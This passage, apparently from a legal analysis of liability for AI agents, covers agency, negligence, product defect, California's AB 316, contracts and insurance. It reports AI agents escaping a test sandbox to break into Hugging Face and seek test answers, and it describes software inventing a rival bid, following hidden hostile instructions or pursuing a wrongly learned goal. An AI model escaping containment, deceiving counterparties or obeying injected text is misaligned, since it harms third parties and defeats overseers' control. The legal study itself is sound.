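| It breaks into a rival's computers to find a cheaper supplier | Within scope, unless too extreme | Open to dispute |

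An AI agent that follows hidden text or a goal wrongly learned in training is like the drunken seaman. Its act doesn't help the wholesaler, so the wholesaler has a defense under the purpose test. Under Friendly's foreseeable-risk test, the lack of benefit doesn't matter. Companies that let AI agents read web pages know that some pages contain hostile instructions, and the danger remains even if they take reasonable precautions. A wrongly learned goal is harder for a deployer to detect, but Friendly's test doesn't require the deployer to have been careless.

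The break-in reverses the result. The software is trying to reduce the wholesaler's costs, which satisfies the purpose test. But hacking is not characteristic of buying stock, and the wholesaler could argue that no ordinary purchasing department creates that risk. The other side would describe the activity as running an AI agent with internet access, which would make the break-in much less surprising. Under Lior's broad view of foreseeability, the second description would probably prevail. Each well-publicized incident would also make that description more persuasive, so a deployer's liability could grow even if it kept using its software in the same way.

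Act C might be harder for an English court than either American test suggests. The wholesaler entrusted its software with buying stock, not with managing other companies' reservations, so the cancellation might fall outside the software's field of activities. But the software was probably acting for the wholesaler's business, whereas Skelton acted out of a grudge. It also canceled the reservation through the same portal it used for authorized purchases, and perhaps in the same session. Timing alone isn't enough after *Morrison*, but together with the business purpose it gives the buyer a fairly good argument for a close connection.

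## Liability that does not depend on agency: negligence, defective products and statute

If a court won't treat the wholesaler's software as an employee, even by analogy, the buyer in Act C can recover only by showing that a company itself did something wrong. The wholesaler may have set the software up carelessly, or the developer may have sold a defective product.

A negligence claim has the same basic elements whether the harm involves a truck or an AI agent. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind whose risk made the conduct careless.

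### Carelessness in choosing, configuring and supervising

Section 7.05 of the Restatement of Agency makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Claimants use this rule against firms that hired a driver without checking for convictions, or kept a guard on after complaints of violence. For an AI agent, selecting would mean choosing a product suited to the task, and controlling would cover the prompt, the tools and the spending limits. Leaving the software running after a warning would be like keeping the guard on after complaints.

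The section can apply only by analogy, since software isn't an agent in the Restatement's sense. Some courts also allow these claims only if the employee committed a tort, which would again raise the question of whether a program can commit one. An ordinary negligence claim avoids both difficulties, because an owner can be liable for carelessly maintaining a tool such as a forklift even though the tool isn't an agent and can't commit a tort.

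The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the wholesaler's software cancels about 40 reservations a year, nearly always the wholesaler's own. Having a manager check each cancellation would cost $4, or $160 a year. If the unchecked software has a 2% chance each year of canceling another company's reservation, at a loss of $30,000, the expected loss is $600 a year and skipping the check is careless. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected loss is $60 and skipping the check is reasonable.

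Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and for a new product nobody may know the probability. But some precautions are so easy that the probability hardly matters. A purchasing agent has no good reason to cancel another company's reservation, so blocking that action would have been almost no burden to the wholesaler, provided it knew the action was possible. If it didn't know, a court would ask whether a careful company would have found out, which might have taken only a few minutes on the portal. PocketOS would have a better excuse for not knowing, given what Railway conceded about its tokens.

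Official guidance can help show what a careful company does. Baker McKenzie describes guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommending human oversight, logging and "least-privilege access", which means giving software only the access its task requires. A claimant could use this against a deployer that granted broad permissions because narrowing them was tedious. The deployer might reply that everyone in its industry does the same, which would be relevant but not conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held a tug owner responsible for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs didn't have them.

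### Foreseeing and causing the harm

The buyer must prove that interference with other users was one of the risks that made the setup careless, but not that anyone at the wholesaler could have predicted this particular cancellation. A company that connects an AI agent to a shared portal can foresee that risk. The wholesaler's position would be stronger if the portal's documentation had stated that buyers could cancel only their own reservations, because the portal's operator would then look more at fault than the wholesaler.

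The buyer also has to show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the cancellation. If the missing precaution was a request for approval, the wholesaler could argue that its manager would have clicked "approve" without reading, as on the previous 200 occasions. This defense is awkward because the wholesaler would be admitting to another kind of carelessness. The buyer would do better to argue that the wholesaler should have blocked the action, because a court does not need to know why the model cancelled to see that a block would have prevented it.

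Causation is harder to prove when the alleged fault is the choice of model. Suppose a safer model was available that makes half as many wrongful cancellations. The chance that it would have avoided this one is then only 50%, just short of "more likely than not". Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts can extend the solutions they already use in medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped. One of those solutions is to award damages in proportion to the patient's lost chance of a better outcome. Not every state accepts this approach, and those that do have mostly used it for illness and death, so the buyer in Act C would be asking a court to extend it considerably.

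### Financial loss without physical damage

Duty may be the buyer's biggest obstacle, because the $30,000 loss involved no physical injury or property damage. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and most states have a similar general duty to avoid injuring people or damaging property. But American courts recognize no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident, mainly because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money.

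Courts make exceptions. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor for business lost through delays in renovating the premises, even though the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. But in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court refused to let businesses recover income they lost when a large gas leak drove away their customers.

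Act C partly resembles each case. It has one identifiable victim, so allowing the claim would not lead to thousands of others. But the contractor in *J'Aire* was working on the restaurant's own premises, whereas the wholesaler's purchasing was never meant to serve the other buyer. A court could decide either way, but many would probably reject the claim.

The supplier in Act B has a stronger claim, because negligent misrepresentation is an established exception to the rule on financial loss. Moffatt won against Air Canada on the same claim. The supplier would argue that the wholesaler was careless to let software make statements about rival bids without anyone checking them. Some states, however, restrict the exception to defendants whose business is supplying information.

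### Wrongs that require intent

If a human buyer had deliberately canceled a competitor's reservation to get the stock, the natural claim would be intentional interference with contract, which covers purely financial loss. The claim requires that the defendant knew of the contract and either meant to disrupt it or knew that disruption was almost certain. Nobody at the wholesaler knew about the reservation. A fraud claim in Act B faces the same difficulty.

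Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports Senate testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access. Ohm thinks civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to hold an AI agent's creators liable for its actions, even though he doesn't regard those actions as independent of them.

Ayres and Balkin treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, so a law that depends on intention would let the people behind them escape liability. They therefore propose judging conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Where a rule requires intent, the law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The underlying principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

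The outcome in Act C could depend on what a court applies an objective standard to. The court could ask whether the wholesaler set up its software with reasonable care, which is the negligence claim again. Or it could ask whether a reasonable buyer would have made the cancellation. A reasonable buyer plainly would not have, so the wholesaler would be liable even if it had been careful. The second approach fits the principle better, since a wholesaler that had employed a human buyer would have been liable for the act itself. But it is close to vicarious liability, so a judge who rejects the analogy with employees may be reluctant to adopt it.

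Courts could also go too far in ascribing intent to software. The law treats a person who clicks on the wrong line as having made a mistake. If courts presumed that software intends every foreseeable consequence of its acts, they could treat a misreading of the booking screen as a deliberate wrong, possibly with punitive damages. They would have to let evidence of a mistake rebut the presumption.

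Gervais and Nay define intent functionally, by what a system does rather than whether it has a mind. A court applying this definition to Act C could check the log for signs that the software identified the reservation as another company's, worked out that canceling it would free the stock, and then canceled it. That pattern would count as intent, unlike a click on the wrong line. This test distinguishes the two versions of Act C better than a blanket presumption does, but the log it depends on may be misleading or missing. Even a clear finding of functional intent would concern only the software, so the buyer would still need a reason to hold the wholesaler liable.

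### When an unwanted act is a product defect

The developer may be liable if its product was defective. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided foreseeable harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The third kind is a failure to warn of a foreseeable danger. Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, so it applies however careful the manufacturer was.

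For product liability to apply, courts have to accept that software is a product, and the traditional definition covers tangible goods. They have begun to do so for some AI applications. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims to proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. In California, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after the death of their son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings strict liability and negligence claims over both the design of ChatGPT and a failure to warn. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinates their suit with similar ones as complex litigation but doesn't decide whether any of the claims are sound.

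Outsiders have brought claims like these too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a suit by a woman who says she reported an abusive user to OpenAI. According to her complaint, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing to restrict the account. She alleges negligence, design defect and failure to warn. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and PPC Land (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the grounds. These cases all concern what a chatbot told people, mostly in connection with violence or self-harm, so they provide limited guidance on an AI agent that makes a bad purchase.

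An unwanted but permitted act is hard to describe as a defect. The one-year contract in Act A was unwanted only because the wholesaler preferred to stay flexible, a preference it never expressed and the developer had no way of knowing. Another company might have welcomed a fixed price for a year. If the wholesaler's preference made the product defective, the same software would be defective for one customer but not for another.

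A claim based on Act C is more promising, since no honest deployer wants its software to cancel a stranger's reservation. The buyer could propose an alternative design that requires confirmation before any step that affects somebody else. But the product may already have had that feature, and the wholesaler may have switched it off. The developer could also point out that customers pay for software that acts without constant approval, and that a version requiring approval for everything would be safer but not very useful.

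A single bad act is weak evidence of a bad design, because every AI agent makes some mistakes, as people do. To prove the design was bad, the buyer would need error rates from many deployments and some proof that the alternative design would have lowered them without causing worse problems elsewhere. The developer holds most of that information.

Manufacturing defects don't fit much better, because every customer usually gets the same model and the wholesaler's copy was no different from the others. Herbosch acknowledges that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects doesn't fit AI neatly, but argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants considerably, since they wouldn't have to propose a better design. But it would require a standard for adequate data, and a developer that chose its data deliberately could argue that the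 model came out as designed.

Even if the buyer in Act C proved a defect, they might not recover, because product liability mainly protects people and their property and usually excludes purely financial loss. A claim would be much easier to make if an AI agent injured someone by operating a warehouse crane badly than if it only lost the buyer money by misusing a booking portal.

### California's AB 316

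The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The wholesaler is therefore covered as a user, its software supplier as a developer, and any firm that customized the software as a modifier. The section defines AI broadly and has no exception for small firms or private individuals.

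It removes one defense. A defendant can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" that the plaintiff suffered. It then preserves two things:

- any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability;
- other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

The second half of the statute addresses its critics' concern. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, quotes the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. They feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that legislators amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available.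 The final text describes those three issues in nearly the same terms as the critics did.

The statute's practical effect is probably modest. The committee found no defendant that had succeeded with the forbidden defense, and its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill doesn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The buyer in Act C would still have to establish a duty of care, and the statute doesn't change the rule on financial loss.

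Courts may also find it hard to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones. The wholesaler can't argue that the software acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, and its main evidence for that might be that the software acts unpredictably. Courts could sensibly admit that evidence on whether the wholesaler took reasonable care, but not as a reason to treat the software as the responsible party.

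Whether AB 316 also prevents a frolic argument depends on how the deployer frames it. If a California court did treat the software as an employee, the buyer would have to prove that the cancellation was within the scope of employment, an element of a vicarious liability claim. The committee stresses that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims and that defendants may offer evidence in rebuttal. The wholesaler could therefore argue that canceling other companies' reservations was unrelated to the work it had assigned the software.

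The wholesaler could not argue that it isn't responsible because the software developed a goal of its own. That argument restates, in the language of employment law, the defense that the statute forbids. Yao's "computational frolic" has the same weakness, at least when it releases a user because the software adopted a new aim. A private purpose is the usual basis for a frolic by a human employee, so the statute seems to rule out most of the frolic argument, though it doesn't mention frolic. A deployer whose software followed a stranger's hidden instructions has a stronger defense, since the statute still allows evidence of another person's fault. The statute doesn't make software an employee, however, and a court that regards the wholesaler's AI agent as a tool would never reach the question of frolic.

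### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which were running on experimental models, had no permission to do this. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

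That August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who is liable for such an intrusion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows public authorities to have a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a whole community shares) stopped.

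Neither claim requires the state to show that the software was legally OpenAI's agent. The complaint calls the intrusion "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately left out protections that its public products have, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

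OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" since July that includes technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. The state's allegations remain unproven.

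These facts differ from Act C in ways that help each side. OpenAI had built controls to keep its agents in, so a court can examine whether those controls were good enough. The wholesaler had no control that failed, so the buyer must argue that it should have had one. OpenAI can say that it tried to prevent the harm, but it was testing models for their ability to attack computers and, according to the complaint, knew that they misbehaved. The wholesaler was using an ordinary purchasing product and may have had no warning.

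The suit is also a poor model for someone who wants compensation. The state seeks court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. A company that had to rebuild its systems after such an attack would probably have to sue for the cost itself, most likely in negligence.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar view of who is responsible. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he criticized language that makes AI agents sound human as a way of shielding companies. In remarks that Zweifel-Keegan quotes, he said that "[i]f someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson thought existing law should be enforced before anyone writes new law. Reports the following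 week confirmed an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

Ferguson's example fits a company that asks for something harmful and gets it. It is less helpful for Act C, because nobody told the software to cancel the reservation. The instruction was to keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost, and the dispute is about what the instruction left out. His remark rules out blaming the software, much as AB 316 does, but a company can be the only possible defendant without having broken any rule.

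### Harm that careful companies still cause

Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. In the earlier example, a wholesaler whose software had a 0.2% yearly chance of canceling someone else's reservation was entitled to skip a check that cost more than it saved. Among 500 such wholesalers, an average of one buyer a year would lose $30,000. Every wholesaler would have behaved reasonably, so none would owe the buyer anything in negligence.

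Defenders of negligence can fairly reply that the law leaves victims to bear many accidental losses, and that a loss from a careful company's harmless-looking mistake could reasonably be one of them. But if a human buyer had deliberately canceled the reservation to get the stock, the wholesaler would have had to pay, however carefully it had hired and supervised that person. Under negligence, replacing the buyer with software removes the victim's claim, the result Ayres and Balkin's principle is supposed to prevent.

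The objection is more serious for some victims than for others. Herbosch separates liability for voluntary reliance on AI agents from liability for harm to outsiders, because people differ in how much control they have over the use of AI. He contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their care. PocketOS resembles the driver, since it chose its coding agent and could have chosen another or kept its backups somewhere else. The buyer in Act C resembles the patient, since it had no say in what software the wholesaler used and may not have known the wholesaler used any. An uncompensated loss is much harder to justify for that buyer than for a company that accepted the risk in return for cheaper work.

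American law imposes strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when everyone takes care, such as blasting with explosives. Herbosch cites a proposal by Renee Henson to extend this rule to AI. The rule requires a highly significant risk of physical harm and an activity that is not in common use. Ordering stock through a web portal creates almost no risk of physical harm, and AI agents that do so are becoming more common. A court that wanted to compensate the buyer without finding fault could more easily extend the rules that make employers liable for their employees' acts.

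## Which party pays: developers, deployers, users and the contracts between them

The rules on employers' liability assume that a victim can identify the employer. When a human buyer lies to a supplier, one company has usually hired, trained and instructed that buyer. But several companies may have shaped the email in which the wholesaler's AI agent invented a rival bid, and their contracts with one another may decide who ultimately pays.

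### Who controls what the software does

The invented bid in Act B cost the supplier $9,000. Any of these could have contributed to it:

- In training, the developer may have rewarded the model for low prices without penalizing false statements.
- The product's standing instructions, which the wholesaler can't see, may tell the model to negotiate hard.
- The wholesaler's own prompt asked for the lowest cost and didn't mention honesty.
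- That morning, the purchasing manager may have typed "get at least 15% off".

The training and the standing instructions may come from different companies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes model providers from agent providers, which build products on someone else's model. None of these parties has full control. The wholesaler can't retrain the model, and the developer doesn't know which supplier the software is writing to. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit could treat the user as the one who acted because it only had to decide who "accesses" a website, but a court that has to allocate $9,000 must decide more than that.

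### Shadow principals

Lee calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents because they have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over software that supposedly acts for its user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* credits Lee with coining the term. But Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the term three months before the date on Lee's paper, applying it to a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

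Lee also claims that shadow principals undermine the goals of agency law. One goal is to put the consequences of an act on the person who chose to work through someone else and directs the work. If the developer's training produced the lie in Act B, the wholesaler would pay for a choice it didn't make and couldn't see.

Another goal is to keep the agent loyal. The Regulatory Review describes a developer that configures a shopping agent to favor retailers that share revenue with it. A human agent who secretly took such payments would breach section 8.02 of the Restatement, which forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business. But here the developer takes the money, and it may never have agreed to be the shopper's agent.

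A developer that hosts its own model can change how every agent running on it negotiates by updating the model. This control distinguishes the developer from a previous employer who taught a human agent certain habits. If a buyer learned to bluff at an earlier job, nobody treats that employer as a principal, and the employer has no way to change how all its former staff negotiate.

Lee's claim therefore seems right about loyalty, but it's too strong if it means that third parties lose their protection. The supplier in Act B can sue the wholesaler, whose name was on the email, and the developer's hidden influence doesn't weaken the supplier's case. Lee would adapt existing fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, to account for shadow principals. That would help the shopper but not the supplier, because the software invented the bid to benefit the wholesaler.

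### Borrowed employees, subagents and joint principals

Courts have dealt with divided control before, most often when one company lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbor authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The stevedores could tell the driver what to move, but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the harbor authority liable, even though the parties had agreed in the hire contract that the driver was the stevedores' employee.

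If a court treated the software as a borrowed employee, the wholesaler would resemble the stevedores insofar as it chose what to buy and left the negotiating style to the developer. But the wholesaler could also have controlled the style by adding a sentence to its prompt or reviewing messages before they went out. A comment to section 7.03 of the Restatement favors placing liability on the employer that was better able to prevent the injury, which in Act B could be either company.

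Courts can sometimes hold both companies liable. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for the same worker's carelessness, since both were entitled to control him, and divided the cost equally. That approach seems to fit Act B best, and each company would pay $4,500. It fits less well if the wholesaler downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers, because the developer then has no continuing control and is more like a college that once trained the worker.

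The company that develops the software is more plausibly the legal agent, with the software as its tool, as with the imaginary literary agency LitAI. The rules on subagents would instead treat the software as the developer's helper. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) considers whether companies that provide AI agents to carry out transactions could themselves be legal agents, and warns that they could become liable under agency law. It also reports that some providers' terms already state that an agency relationship exists, which can benefit the providers.

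In Act B, this would give the supplier two possible defendants, since an agent remains liable for its own torts. It would also give the wholesaler a claim against the developer for doing the job badly. To avoid this, a developer could deny in its terms that it is anyone's agent, but under section 1.02 of the Restatement the label isn't decisive. The supplier would still have to prove a tort, and nobody at the developer knew that the bid was false.

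The developer doesn't fit the rule on joint principals well. Under section 3.16, two or more people can appoint one agent to act for them in the same matter, as when siblings hire a broker to sell a house they inherited. The developer wasn't buying stock and gained nothing from the discount. The case for treating it as a joint principal would be stronger if its fee were a tenth of whatever the software saved, because it would then have earned money from the lie too.

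These doctrines can divide a loss between companies whose roles are known, but the supplier has only an email from the wholesaler. To show that the developer controlled how the software negotiated, the supplier would need training records and standing instructions that it could probably get only through a lawsuit. The obscurity that Lee describes hurts third parties most when they have to prove this kind of control.

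### Terms, caps and indemnities

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents on the most they will pay suppliers. The company using it could face antitrust scrutiny, and then a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. The company's liability to outsiders depends on the law, but its contract with the vendor may determine who ultimately pays.

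That contract can't take away a victim's claim. The buyer in Act C never signed the developer's terms, just as the injured man in *Mersey Docks* never signed the crane hire agreement. But the terms can determine how much the wholesaler gets back after paying the buyer.

A responsibility clause makes the customer responsible for whatever the software does through the customer's account. A cap limits what the developer owes, often to the fees for the previous twelve months. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability to an outsider, and either the customer or the developer can give one. If the wholesaler has indemnified the developer and the buyer sues the developer successfully, the wholesaler has to reimburse the developer.

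Gabison and Xian explain why both sides want such terms. Users often can't tell whether an AI agent has a defect, and may be unable to fix one they find, which is a reason to hold providers liable. But providers can't anticipate everything customers will do with their products, so they don't want unlimited risk. Gabison and Xian draw on the economist Ronald Coase to argue that contracts are the best way to divide the risk, once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable to begin with.

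This works best when the parties bargain. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on AI agents might negotiate a higher cap, but a wholesaler that pays $1,000 a month will probably have to accept the developer's standard form. The buyer in Act C has no part in the negotiation.

In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury. That is little help to the wholesaler, which alleges that the developer was careless. California's AB 316 probably doesn't help either, because it only stops a defendant from blaming the software's autonomy, and a developer that invokes a cap is relying on a term its customer accepted.

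Desai and Riedl warn that the more people attribute independent agency to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. A developer can limit its liability in much the same way, without claiming that its software is independent, by using a contract clause that makes the customer responsible. The developer has a good chance of shifting responsibility to a business customer this way, although Air Canada failed to shift responsibility to its chatbot.

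### Insurance exclusions

The wholesaler may also hope to pass the loss to an insurer. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI-related losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of Verisk that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

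The broadest of these forms is CG 40 47 (wording in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). It excludes claims arising from generative AI from a general liability policy, whether they are for physical injury, property damage or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained machine-learning system with "the ability to create content or responses".

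That definition depends on what a system *can* create. If an AI agent swings a warehouse crane into a worker, it hasn't created content in the ordinary sense, but the insurer could still rely on the exclusion if the model behind the agent can write text.

In Act C, this exclusion may make no difference, because an ordinary general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered the claim even without it. Nobody was hurt, the buyer's loss was purely financial, and a canceled reservation isn't an advertising injury.

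Errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial loss from mistakes in a company's work, is more likely to help, although many policies cover only services to clients. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for this kind of policy. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a version that continues "by any person or entity". The exclusion might therefore apply even if the wholesaler used no AI and its staff passed on a mistake from a supplier's chatbot.

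*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion that applies only to AI use "by the insured". But it excludes all claims "in any way involving" that use, as well as the cost of defending them. Defending Act C in court could easily cost more than $30,000.

Because an *alleged* use of AI can be enough to exclude insurance coverage, victims should be careful how they describe what happened. If the buyer alleges that a rogue AI canceled the reservation, the insurer may not have to pay. A complaint that a manager gave a login too many permissions has a slightly better chance of being covered, though the insurer would almost certainly reply that the claim still involves AI.

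It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. By April, insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own equivalents. But a filing shows that an insurer has prepared to use an exclusion, not how many policies include it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them when Jergler (2026) interviewed him for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

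Insurers are reasonably concerned because, as Lyons explains, AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little loss history on which to base prices. If 500 wholesalers use the same model, one bad update could lead all of them to cancel other companies' reservations in the same week.

Some insurers see this as a business opportunity. Big I describes a policy from Testudo that covers a third party's financial loss from negligent acts or errors "arising from AI outputs". The wholesaler could buy such a policy, which might well cover Act C if the insurer accepted that a cancellation is an output.

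### Following the $30,000

Suppose the buyer in Act C overcomes the obstacles to a negligence claim and wins $30,000 from the wholesaler. The wholesaler's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at twelve months' fees, or $12,000. The wholesaler's errors and omissions policy would cover the claim if it didn't contain an exclusion like Berkley's. The table leaves out legal costs and deductibles.

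| Situation | Buyer bears | Wholesaler bears | Developer bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer broke the contract, and the policy has no AI exclusion | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Developer broke the contract, and the policy excludes AI | $0 | $18,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Contract makes the wholesaler responsible, and the policy excludes AI | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer broke the contract, the policy excludes AI, and the wholesaler is insolvent | $27,000 | Its other creditors gain $9,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

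Without the exclusion, the insurer would pay the buyer, take over the wholesaler's claim against the developer and recover up to the cap. With the exclusion, the wholesaler bears that $18,000 itself. The cap only limits recovery, so the wholesaler gets nothing from the developer unless it can show that the developer owes it something, which a responsibility clause may prevent.

Suppose the wholesaler is insolvent, with $48,000 left and $570,000 owed to other unsecured creditors. The developer's $12,000 is added to the $48,000 rather than going directly to the buyer. That makes $60,000 to cover debts of $600,000, including the buyer's $30,000 claim, so each creditor gets ten cents on the dollar. The buyer receives $3,000, of which only $600 comes from the developer's payment. The other creditors receive $57,000, which is $9,000 more than if the software had never canceled the reservation.

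This assumes that the developer must pay as soon as the wholesaler becomes liable. If the contract only requires the developer to reimburse what the wholesaler has paid, the developer would owe far less.

Insurance matters most to the buyer in this situation. Liability policies normally remain in force when the policyholder goes bankrupt, and a victim who has won a judgment can often collect from the insurer. An AI exclusion therefore costs a solvent wholesaler money, but mainly hurts the buyer once the wholesaler is insolvent.

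The buyer could also sue the developer directly. The buyer never agreed to the $12,000 cap, so it could recover more than that. If a court found the two companies equally at fault, the buyer could collect the full $30,000 from the developer in a state with joint and several liability, but only $15,000 in a state where each defendant pays just its own share. The developer's indemnity from the wholesaler, if it has one, would now be nearly worthless. But the buyer would first have to get around the rule against recovering purely financial loss, which is at least as hard against the developer.

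### Companies that can't pay

A company can also arrange to be unable to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay what it legally owes for harm it has caused. For example, the wholesaler could set up a subsidiary with $5,000 in the bank and have it run the purchasing software. Suppliers could protect themselves by asking the wholesaler for a guarantee, but the buyer in Act C couldn't, because it doesn't deal with either company.

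Agency law sometimes defeats this kind of arrangement, because a subsidiary, unlike software, is a legal person and can be its parent's agent. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly owned ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court said that an owner who uses a company to carry on his own business is liable for its acts, as an employer would be. But the court rejected the complaint as it stood, because a company's having few assets or being part of a larger business wasn't enough to make its owner liable.

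*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) gives a larger example from shipping. After a 1990 law effectively removed dollar limits on liability for oil spills in the United States, some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. Such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The first figure predates the law by ten years, so the law may explain only part of the rise.

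The best-known statistical evidence comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They used a regression to study small firms' entry into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when employers' potential liability to workers rose sharply. They measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens, and found that small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a higher rate. They estimated that this effect increased the number of small corporations by about 20%, and explained that large firms had divested the most dangerous steps of their production.

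Van 't Veld and colleagues show that the same correlation could arise without any divestment. A small firm can escape part of a large judgment through bankruptcy, so greater liability may give it a cost advantage over a rival that would have to pay in full. They regard this as an additional explanation, because Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found more direct evidence that firms exposed to liability were less likely to keep production steps in-house. But that study used the same data and shares an author with the original, so it isn't independent confirmation.

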